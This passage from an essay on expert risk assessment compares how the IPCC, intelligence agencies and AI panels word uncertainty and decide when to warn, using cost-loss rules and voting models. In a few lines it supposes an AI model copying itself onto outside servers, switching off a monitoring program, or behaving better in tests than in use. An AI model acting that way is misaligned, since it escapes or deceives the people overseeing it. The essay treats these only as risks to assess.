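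Consensus may protect the experts as well. A minister who dislikes a finding can attack a lone scientist more easily than a text that the minister's own government helped to write. The UN panel's vague disclaimer offers similar protection, because a member from an authoritarian country can sign an unwelcome report without taking responsibility for any particular sentence. Naming every dissenter would remove that protection.

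This defence fails if the pressure comes from inside the group. Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. If consensus meant that each member could block a sentence, a company would need to influence only one of them.

Political support can also be shallow. After approving the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States said in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. The governments had still approved the text, and other countries could quote it back at them, but they plainly didn't feel bound by it.

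People often complain that consensus produces bland text. Velasco and colleagues list softened wording among the costs of line-by-line approval, and De Pryck cites critics who find "least-common denominator generalities" in IPCC summaries. People who write and read intelligence estimates have made the same complaint for decades. If one agency thinks the chance of an attack is 10% and another thinks it is 50%, both can sign a sentence saying that an attack "might" happen. Dissenting takes more effort, because the agency's representative has to win over the agency's head, annoy colleagues from other agencies and risk being wrong in print.

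What happens when experts can't agree affects how strongly they word their findings. An IPCC author who refuses to soften a sentence may lose it altogether, and so has a reason to accept a weaker one. An intelligence officer can keep the strong sentence and let the other agency print its objection, which gives both sides less reason to settle for "might". Bengio can settle a disagreement himself. The UN panel may have a procedure for disagreements, but it hasn't made one public.

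For AI, the most valuable support would come from the United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading models. Neither AI report has clearly secured it. The United States voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had a nominee from the US government, but the 2026 edition lists China and not the United States among the nominating countries. Because governments don't approve either report, both avoid the bargaining that IPCC reports go through, but neither can claim that every government stands behind its text.

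The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and amend its wording, with a two-thirds majority required for each amendment. A single hostile government could have publicly objected to a warning but not removed it. A large enough bloc could have removed it, and such a bloc could plausibly form on AI because most countries buy the technology from the same two countries.

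## How uncertainty is put into words and numbers

Experts can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had produced the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had assumed much lower odds.

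Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recounts asking the other board members what odds they had meant by "serious possibility." One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the others. No attack came, but nobody could say how wrong the estimate had been, because the phrase had covered everything from 20% to 80%.

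Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions. Their second scale had five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. The middle level was an even chance, followed by "probably not" at about 30% and "almost certainly not" at about 7%.

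They also wanted analysts to stop putting adjectives in front of "possible". When an event's odds can be roughly estimated, as with a three-legged horse winning a race, the analyst should give them. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. A reader who saw the word alone would then know to make contingency plans, provided that analysts hadn't overused it on trivial matters.

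In a footnote, Kent noted another problem that directly affects warnings. A 30% chance of something terrible is very important, but an analyst who follows the chart has to call it "improbable", which sounds like a reason to stop worrying. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the project gave language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds that the writer couldn't defend if asked. Their view won out for a long time, and in a note later added to the essay, the CIA concedes that Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and common standards followed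 in 2007.

### Three official scales

American analysts now choose their words from a list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out with approximate figures. The IPCC's list comes from the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues. Each of the three lists has seven main terms.

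| IPCC | Probability | US directive | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| **Likely** | **66–100%** | **Likely** | **55–80%** | **Likely** | **55–75%** |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
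| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |

American and British intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The terms differ even more at 40%. If three bodies all thought there was a 40% chance that somebody would steal a dangerous AI model within a year, an IPCC-style panel would call the theft "about as likely as not", British analysts would call it "a realistic possibility", and American analysts would call it "unlikely". A minister who read all three assessments would reasonably conclude that the experts disagreed.

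The scales also differ at the low end, where many people would place an AI catastrophe. A British analyst would describe both a 4% chance and a 0.1% chance as "remote", although the first is forty times as large and would justify far more spending. The American scale stops at 1%. Only the IPCC's scientific scale has a separate term for chances below 1%.

Definitions also differ between allies and change over time. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American scale with the one British Defence Intelligence then used, and found that the two differed on every phrase. "Realistic possibility" started at 25% in that British version and now starts at 40%.

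### When IPCC authors may give odds

IPCC authors have a second scale, for confidence, which largely determines when they can use the first. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement across the literature as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, although authors have some freedom in how they combine them. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

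Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six situations, from the worst understood to the best:

- If scientists barely understand a process or cannot measure it, authors report only the evidence and agreement.
- If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they add a confidence level where they can.
- The same applies if they know only the order of magnitude.
- If they can give a range, they attach a likelihood to it when possible, and otherwise only a confidence level.
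- If they can work out a probability, they state the likelihood, and their confidence should be high or very high.
- If they can work out a full distribution of probabilities, they publish it, again with high or very high confidence.

The probabilities can come from expert judgment as well as from models or measurements, and the guidance suggests formal methods for collecting that judgment. It also suggests that authors write down their individual views before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

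Agreement is not among the grounds for confidence in either intelligence system. American analysts consider their sources, their logic and how well they understand the topic. British analysts rate the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex or volatile the subject is. Counting agreement could determine whether a warning includes a probability. If the four experts who feared a 20% chance of disaster and their 36 calmer colleagues had all published their estimates, the disagreement would lower confidence under the IPCC's rules. Authors would then normally leave out the odds, so greater disagreement about a danger makes readers less likely to learn how probable anyone thinks it is.

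American analysts do not need high confidence to state a likelihood. ODNI tells them that they "should not avoid difficult judgments" just to reduce the risk of being wrong. But they must put a confidence level and a likelihood in separate sentences, because readers mix them up. An analyst can therefore write that an attack is likely and say in the next sentence that confidence in this judgment is low. The UK government objects to sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they seem to contain a judgment but leave the reader to guess what it is.

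When the cause of a disaster is very uncertain, IPCC guidance allows authors to assess the cause and the effect separately, and it recommends considering this for severe outcomes. In a hypothetical example, an AI panel could say that it has little idea whether a model will copy itself onto outside servers, but high confidence that engineers would struggle to remove every copy if it did. This would at least be more useful than saying that the combined scenario "may" occur.

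How often the IPCC gives odds also depends on the subject. According to the IPCC's *Annex A*, the physical scientists of Working Group I mostly used likelihoods in the 2007 report. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, mixed likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III, which covers ways to limit it, reported only evidence and agreement. The 2010 guidance was meant to give all three a common approach, but it is still easier to put odds on the temperature than on what governments will do about it. Many AI risks depend on what companies and governments do, so in this respect they look more like Working Group III's subject than Working Group I's.

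### Climate change in an intelligence estimate

The National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) was the US intelligence agencies' first national estimate on climate change. ODNI described it as the consensus view of all 18 parts of the intelligence community. The estimate takes its science largely from the IPCC and US government agencies. The analysts set aside the small minorities of scientists who think climate change isn't happening or who consider it a near-term threat to human existence. They spent most of their effort on how governments would behave.

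US intelligence agencies judged that countries were collectively "unlikely to meet the Paris goals". The closest equivalent in the IPCC's 2022 report was a conditional finding that warming would be likely to exceed 1.5°C this century if countries did what they had pledged for 2030. The IPCC did not forecast whether countries would keep those pledges, and it is hard to imagine the same governments approving a sentence saying they wouldn't.

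The analysts also judged that the physical effects of climate change were "likely" to worsen disputes between states. They had only low to moderate confidence in how those effects would damage US security and in when and where tensions would arise. An IPCC author with that level of confidence would normally not state a likelihood. This is the clearest example of the intelligence style, in which analysts give a judgment even when they admit the evidence is thin.

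The estimate gives no numerical odds for its political judgments and has no table defining its terms. It calls meeting the Paris goals "unlikely", which under the US directive means a 20% to 45% chance. That would be surprisingly high, and an ordinary reader could not tell whether the analysts meant it. The estimate also describes a "growing risk" that a country will try to cool the planet on its own, but without numbers, readers can't know whether that risk had grown from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

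The usual contrast between the two traditions is reversed in their assessments of a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. In 2007 the IPCC called a large, abrupt change in these currents this century "very unlikely", which means a chance below 10%. In an annex on events that would change its assessment, the National Intelligence Council wrote that a near-term collapse could shift air temperatures in the North Atlantic region by more than 7°C, but it gave no odds.

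The IPCC's later treatment of the currents shows a weakness in its rules. In August 2021 it reported only "medium confidence" that the currents would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and it gave no likelihood term. Scientists had become less sure that the currents were safe, and the IPCC dropped the 10% ceiling from its summary. This follows the guidance, but it means that policymakers may lose the number at about the time they have more reason to want one.

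### How readers understand the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as its authors intend. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports the first experiment, with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

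The volunteers were in four groups. The first saw the sentences with no explanation of the terms. The second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range. The table below gives the median best estimates for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

| Term | What the IPCC means | Readers without numbers in the text | Readers with numbers in the text |
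|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text had no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. Including numbers lowered this to 41%, which is still rather bad. Having the table of definitions one click away helped only a little. The volunteers also differed widely from one another, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a sentence about past temperatures, and Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that any IPCC author meant that.

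The biggest error was at the low end, where readers took "very unlikely" to mean about one chance in three. So vague wording can make a danger sound larger rather than smaller, and it may do so for a rare catastrophe. This finding calls for some caution because four of the sentences had been rewritten to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and the rewritten versions contained confusing double negatives. However, the researchers report no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

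A much larger study, summarised for the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), gave similar results. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses across 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a FERN news item on the study, reports that only 27% of readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when the numbers were included alongside them.

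Printing the numbers also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which should matter to any body that writes for all UN members. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more.

One could instead change the definitions to suit readers. Ho and colleagues derived ranges from how Americans use the four terms, then tested them against British and Australian answers. At least 40% of those answers matched the new ranges, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's. But part of this gain comes from widening some of the ranges. In one version, "very likely" covers everything from 65% to 100%, which makes readers' answers more likely to match but the term less informative.

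Putting numbers beside the words seems the better remedy, especially since authors can narrow the range when the evidence allows. Budescu suggests that an author who can be more precise than the default range could write "likely (65%–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, readers' answers for "very likely" spanned about 11 percentage points when they saw narrower ranges, compared with 23 when they saw the standard ones.

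IPCC authors disagreed about whether these findings mattered. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, quote Shreekant Gupta, who thought the IPCC should consider the large study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of the latest report and none had seriously objected to the terms. Policymakers may well understand the terms better than volunteers do, and they can ask the authors what they meant. But a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, since nobody on Kent's board had objected to "serious possibility" even though the members understood it differently.

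### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

The main argument for words is that numbers can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The UK government says it avoids figures such as 55% for this reason, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. The worry is reasonable, because an official who reads that there is a 37% chance of a coup may assume that somebody calculated the figure, when it was actually a compromise between three analysts who disagreed.

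A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the American scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and complains that analysts waste time debating whether something is likely or very likely when the customer only needs to know that it's likely. Philosophers and economists have raised a deeper objection. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that many people doubt that a unique event can have a probability at all. If nobody has ever lost control of a highly capable AI system, there are no past cases from which to work out how often it happens.

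One reply is that every event is unique in some way. No two elections are the same, but forecasters can still learn from earlier ones, and deciding which cases are similar is always partly a matter of choice. This reply is weaker for AI than for elections, because people disagree about whether to compare AI with other dangerous technologies or with rule-breaking by current models, and the choice can change the answer enormously.

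The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has made the most sustained case for putting numbers on uncertainty in foreign policy. *War and Chance* (2019) argues that officials often avoid assessing uncertainty and that their decisions suffer for it. Friedman also argues that people can judge the odds of political events coherently and usefully, and that they sometimes cannot choose sensibly without doing so. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. A government that rejects it purely on cost is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1%, whether or not anyone has written that number down.

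The claim that precise figures add only arbitrary detail can also be tested. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them into coarser categories like those that verbal phrases cover, and compared the rounded versions with what happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even when the categories matched the terms recommended to intelligence analysts, so the extra detail was not just noise. An American analyst who thinks the odds are 57% and one who thinks they are 78% would both write "likely", but on average the difference between their estimates is informative.

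This is strong evidence that vagueness is harmful, but weaker evidence that anyone can usefully distinguish a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 6% chance. Tournament forecasters can learn from their mistakes because the answers to their questions soon become known. Nobody gets that kind of practice with catastrophes. Judging how well experts answer long-range AI questions requires looking at their track records rather than their wording.

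Even so, the objection applies mainly to single figures. A panel that believes the chance of some disaster is between 1% and 20% can give that range without false precision. The range would be wide, but a minister would learn from it that the panel had not dismissed the risk and did not think disaster the most likely outcome, two things the word "may" does not convey. Friedman and colleagues recommend keeping verbal descriptions and adding numbers to them, which also allows experts to explain why their range is wide.

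### Where this leaves AI bodies

The IPCC has published probabilities for decades, including some for disasters and some that rest partly on expert judgment. An AI assessment body that publishes none is therefore more reticent than the panel it is modeled on, and it cannot defend the omission as normal practice for scientific panels.

Leaving out odds may be easier to defend for particular risks. Loss of control probably belongs near the bottom of the IPCC's six situations, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree sharply, and IPCC authors might well decline to give odds for it too. Kent would also have allowed a bare "may" for a serious danger whose chances nobody could estimate. By that standard, the UN panel's "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is acceptable.

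But Kent's rule works only if readers know that "may" means "we cannot estimate the odds", not "we think the odds are low". An IPCC author who could not estimate the odds would print "limited evidence, low agreement" beside the finding. A minister who reads that label still does not know how worried to be, but will not take the missing estimate as a sign that the risk is low.

The defence also applies only to the worst-understood risks. A panel could state how likely METR's measure of task length is to double again within a year, or how likely next year's models are to outperform human experts on a given biology test. These questions are much closer to the ones for which the IPCC already gives odds.

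## How sure a body should be before it warns

Suppose a panel publishes an estimate that some harm has a 7% chance of happening. It still has to decide whether 7% is high enough to warn about. That depends on how much a precaution would cost and how much damage it would prevent. Meteorologists have had a simple rule for weighing the two since the early twentieth century.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avert, and p the probability of the harm. A government that does nothing loses L if the harm comes, so on average it loses p × L. A government that takes the precaution pays C whether or not the harm comes. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, that is, when p is greater than C/L. If people act when warned and not otherwise, C/L is also the warning threshold, the probability of harm above which warning is better than silence.

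This threshold is often low in ordinary life. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of C/L from studies of weather forecast users. The ratio was 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners. A council should therefore send out the gritting lorries when the chance of ice is above one in eight. A forecaster who gave no warning until ice was more likely than not would fail nearly everyone who relied on the forecast.

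The rule doesn't require proof, or even that the harm be likely. But it assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that someone can measure C and L on the same scale. It also assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the average cost over many decisions, which poorly suits a catastrophe that can happen only once. A government that especially dreads such an outcome would want to act at a probability below C/L. The rule also treats the choice as now or never, although a government can often wait for better evidence.

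### Whether scientists should set the threshold

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether choosing such a threshold is part of a scientist's job. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists cannot avoid it. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. In Rudner's example, most people would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

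Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously considered the question. Similarly, a panel that reports only well-established findings has chosen a high threshold of evidence, whether or not its members discussed it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The same probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. If a laboratory simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard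 doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer to everyone who has less at stake.

The same would be true of a suspect AI model. Suppose an electricity company could spend $1 million to keep the model off its control systems and avoid a possible $100 million blackout. It should act if the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 1%. A hospital that would have to cancel $40 million of operations to avoid $100 million of harm should act only if the chance exceeds 40%. An expert who thinks the chance is 7% can advise both correctly by giving that figure, whereas "safe" would mislead the company and "unsafe" would mislead the hospital.

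Weather forecasts provide some evidence for Jeffrey's view. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value they would have got from perfect forecasts, but users above 0.6 or below 0.2 got no benefit at all. When forecasters gave probabilities instead and each user applied the right threshold, everyone did better. (These came from a set of model runs and not just a single one, so the comparison is partly between forecasting systems.)

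Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 7% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 7%, and so has already judged the evidence for that number good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and might be fatal to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was faulty but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

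Rudner seems right in principle, since somebody has to decide when to stop checking and publish the number, but the problem is smaller in practice than it sounds. If the true figure is 9% and the panel publishes 7%, the electricity company and the hospital both still make the right choice.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) raised the more practical difficulty that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of experts examined the same slides of rat liver to decide which showed tumours, and their counts differed. The last group, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request, voted when they couldn't agree and described four votes out of seven as a consensus.

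Dioxin will look safer than it is if a pathologist calls every borderline slide harmless, and more dangerous if the pathologist calls them all cancerous. Regulators used the resulting cancer counts to set pollution limits, and Maine weakened its water standards after the 1990 review. The livers of the most heavily dosed rats showed other visible damage, so hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem. A regulator who received only the final cancer rate could not have undone the judgments about individual slides.

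In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists can't always avoid these judgments by estimating the uncertainty at each step and carrying it through to the result. Studies of causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, and nobody knows how often those are wrong about some rare cancers. Douglas adds that people outside science already take into account how serious different errors would be. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients to avoid missing a real one, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

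AI researchers also have to classify borderline cases. If a model switches off a monitoring program while fixing a bug, one researcher may record it as sabotage and another as clumsiness, and later estimates of the risk will depend on the label. Douglas is therefore right that a probability cannot be free of value judgments. But a yes-or-no verdict is no better, because it would contain the same judgments about the evidence plus another about how much risk the public should bear. Jeffrey was right that scientists can leave that last judgment to others.

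### Five experts and a suspected hazard

Experts on a panel more often judge whether a risk deserves a warning than give a probability, so the panel needs a rule for how many of them must favor a warning. The cost-loss rule can also set that number.

In this example, five experts examine suspected hazards without consulting each other. One suspected hazard in ten is real. Each expert flags 70% of the real ones and 20% of the harmless ones. A real hazard causes a loss of 100 unless the government acts, and acting costs 5, so the threshold for acting is a 5% chance that the hazard is real. The experts warn the government when at least a set number of them flag a hazard, and the government acts only when warned. The table shows how the results depend on that number.

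| Votes needed for a warning | Real hazards caught | Harmless cases warned about | Chance the hazard is real at exactly this many votes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 0.8% | 3.5 |
| **2** | **97%** | **26%** | **6.7%** | **2.0** |
| 3 (a majority) | 84% | 6% | 40% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 86% | 5.0 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.03% | 98% | 8.4 |

Requiring unanimity works very badly. The chance that all five experts flag a real hazard is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the government misses five real hazards in every six. Its average loss is 8.4, not much better than the 10 it would lose by never acting. It would lose only 5 if it ignored the experts and acted on every suspicion.

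The best rule is to warn when at least two experts flag a hazard. Of 1,000 suspected hazards, 100 are real and 900 are harmless. Exactly two experts will flag about 13 of the real ones and 184 of the harmless ones, so a hazard with two votes has a 6.7% chance of being real, just above the threshold. Acting on all the two-vote cases costs about 988 and averts losses of about 1,323, so it is worthwhile even though most of the precautions are wasted. A hazard with only one vote has a 0.8% chance of being real, which is too low to justify a warning.

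Insisting on unanimity makes sense only when C/L is above about 0.86, because four of the five votes already imply an 86% chance that the hazard is real. The precaution would have to cost nearly as much as the harm. Shutting down a country's power grid to prevent a blackout might meet that condition. Very few precautions against AI risks would, and testing a model or planning for an emergency certainly would not.

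Requiring unanimity works even worse in larger groups. Forty independent experts with the same accuracy would all flag fewer than one in a million real hazards. With the two kinds of mistake weighted as before, their best rule is to warn on 18 votes, two short of half, and they would then make either kind of mistake in fewer than one in a thousand cases. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that in a large group, the share of votes needed should lie between the rate at which members flag harmless cases and the rate at which they flag real ones, here between 20% and 70%. For other groups, a simple majority can fall outside that range.

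If forty such experts reviewed a harmless case, eight would flag it on average, so if only four did, that would be strong evidence that nothing was wrong. The four deserve more attention if they know something their colleagues don't, such as a company's unpublished test results. A vote count can't show whether they do, which is one reason for dissenters to include their evidence.

### When experts share their sources

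Real experts read the same papers. If all five repeated the verdict of one study that was as accurate as a single expert, their five votes would provide no more information than one. The chance that a unanimously flagged hazard was real would fall from 98% to 28%, and the chance that a hazard nobody flagged was real would rise from less than 0.1% to 4%. The average loss would be about 4.3 however many votes the government required.

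A mixture of copying and independent judgment is more realistic. Suppose the experts repeat a common source in half of all cases and think for themselves in the other half. Warning on two votes is still best, with an average loss of 3.1, compared with 3.3 for a majority and 6.3 for unanimity. But four votes are now much better evidence than five, because experts who disagree can't all be copying the same source. A hazard with four votes still has an 86% chance of being real, while one with five has only about a one-in-three chance.

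AI experts could easily share the same error, because many of them rely on the same few evaluations. If METR's study of task length had overstated the speed of progress, everyone who trusted it would have made the same mistake, and adding more reviewers who had read it would not have helped much. Shared errors can also lead experts to underestimate risk. If models behave better in tests than in use, a whole panel may see nothing to flag.

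### When acting averts only part of the loss

Many precautions only reduce a harm. If a precaution averts a fraction f of the loss, the threshold rises from C/L to C/(f × L). For the five experts, a precaution that prevented half the damage would raise the threshold from 5% to 10%. A majority would then become the best rule, with an average loss of 6.5 compared with 6.8 for two votes. Two votes remain best as long as the precaution averts at least three-quarters of the loss, and unanimity becomes best only when the precaution averts less than about 6%.

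This also affects the decision to wait for more evidence, because a late warning usually averts less of the harm than an early one. If a precaution would avert all of the loss this year but only a tenth of it in three years, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. An expert who waits those three years while the probability climbs from 7% to 40% will be much surer of the danger, but that precaution will no longer be worth taking.

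### When false alarms make people stop listening

The drawback of warning on two votes is that about 71% of the warnings are false alarms, compared with 38% for a majority and under 2% for unanimity. The two-vote share is close to that of a warning system already in use. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms.

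Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out when the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable should have raised the alarm. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, responding costs $60 and the potential loss is $600, so the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 0.1. The boy was therefore right to cry wolf at a 10% chance, even though up to nine in ten of his cries would be false. He may have overestimated how rational the villagers would be about false alarms.

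Roulston and Smith then changed the cost-loss rule so that people obey fewer warnings as false alarms become more common. Disobedience alone doesn't change the best threshold, because people who ignore a warning don't pay for the precaution either. But if raising the threshold makes people more obedient, a much higher threshold can be worthwhile. In one case with a C/L of 0.01, the best threshold was about 0.30, and using it cut average costs by more than half. In that case, high probabilities come up almost as often as low ones, which is unrealistic for rare disasters. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%.

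In the five-expert example, the best rule depends partly on how often the government ignores warnings. Warning on two votes is only slightly better than warning on three, so a majority would become the better rule if the government obeyed every majority warning but ignored more than about 4% of two-vote warnings. For unanimity to beat the two-vote rule, the government would have to obey every unanimous warning but ignore about 80% of two-vote warnings.

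Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings, and by how much. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people soon after tornado warnings and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But the actual rate of false alarms did not predict how many false alarms people thought there were, so it is unclear how the rate would affect their behavior.

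Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. If anything, people were more likely to act if they believed false alarms were common.

Places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that also affect how people behave, so experiments are useful. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2023), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel randomly gave people in Britain accurate forecasts, forecasts with many false alarms or forecasts with many missed alarms. The participants then chose how much to pay for protection against extreme seasons. Those who had seen many false alarms paid less after a warning. Those who had seen many missed alarms paid more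 even without a warning, presumably because they no longer trusted the forecasts to warn them. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast.

On balance, false alarms probably do some damage. The damage could well be enough to favour requiring a majority rather than two votes, but none of these studies found a loss of trust close to what would justify requiring unanimity.

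The damage from a false alarm also depends on how experts word the warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. This makes sense, because someone who hears "7%" expects nothing to happen most of the time. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that agencies can limit the loss of trust by being open with the public.

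These findings may not apply well to AI. A household learns within the hour whether a tornado came, and it may receive several warnings a year. An AI panel might issue one serious warning a year to governments that won't know for a decade whether it was right. With so few warnings, the panel is less likely to exhaust people's patience, but it also has fewer chances to regain their trust after a well-known mistake.

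### What a report of agreement leaves out

Suppose the five experts warn only when they are unanimous and otherwise announce that they have reached no consensus. "No consensus" could then mean that anywhere from none to four of them flagged the hazard, so the chance that it is real could be anywhere from under 0.1% to 86%. On average it is about 8.5%, which is above the 5% threshold. A minister who understood the rule would therefore act whether or not the experts agreed, and would gain nothing by asking them. If the experts instead reported how many of them flagged the hazard, the minister could cut the average loss from 5 to 2.

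Reporting that experts agree can also mislead. A unanimous vote meant a 98% chance of a real hazard when the experts worked independently, but a 28% chance when they all repeated one study, so a minister needs to know how they reached agreement.

Experts can also fail to warn about a risk that deserves a warning, even when they all agree on how likely it is. If every member of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 8%, a minister who could prevent it for 5% of what the damage would cost should do so. But the IPCC's term for 8% is "very unlikely", and a minister told only that the experts all consider the disaster very unlikely will probably do nothing.

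## Whether scientific caution has understated climate risk

Climate science is the best field for checking whether cautious assessment has played down a danger, because some of its projections are decades old and researchers have compared them with what happened. The accusation of reticence also started in climate science.

### Hansen's charge

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2007) blamed "scientific reticence" for the gap between scientists' private worry about sea level rise and their public silence. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. In a lawsuit against California's air regulator, a lawyer for the car manufacturers asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he couldn't think of one on the spot. Yet the scientists he had talked to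 and emailed had seemed deeply worried.

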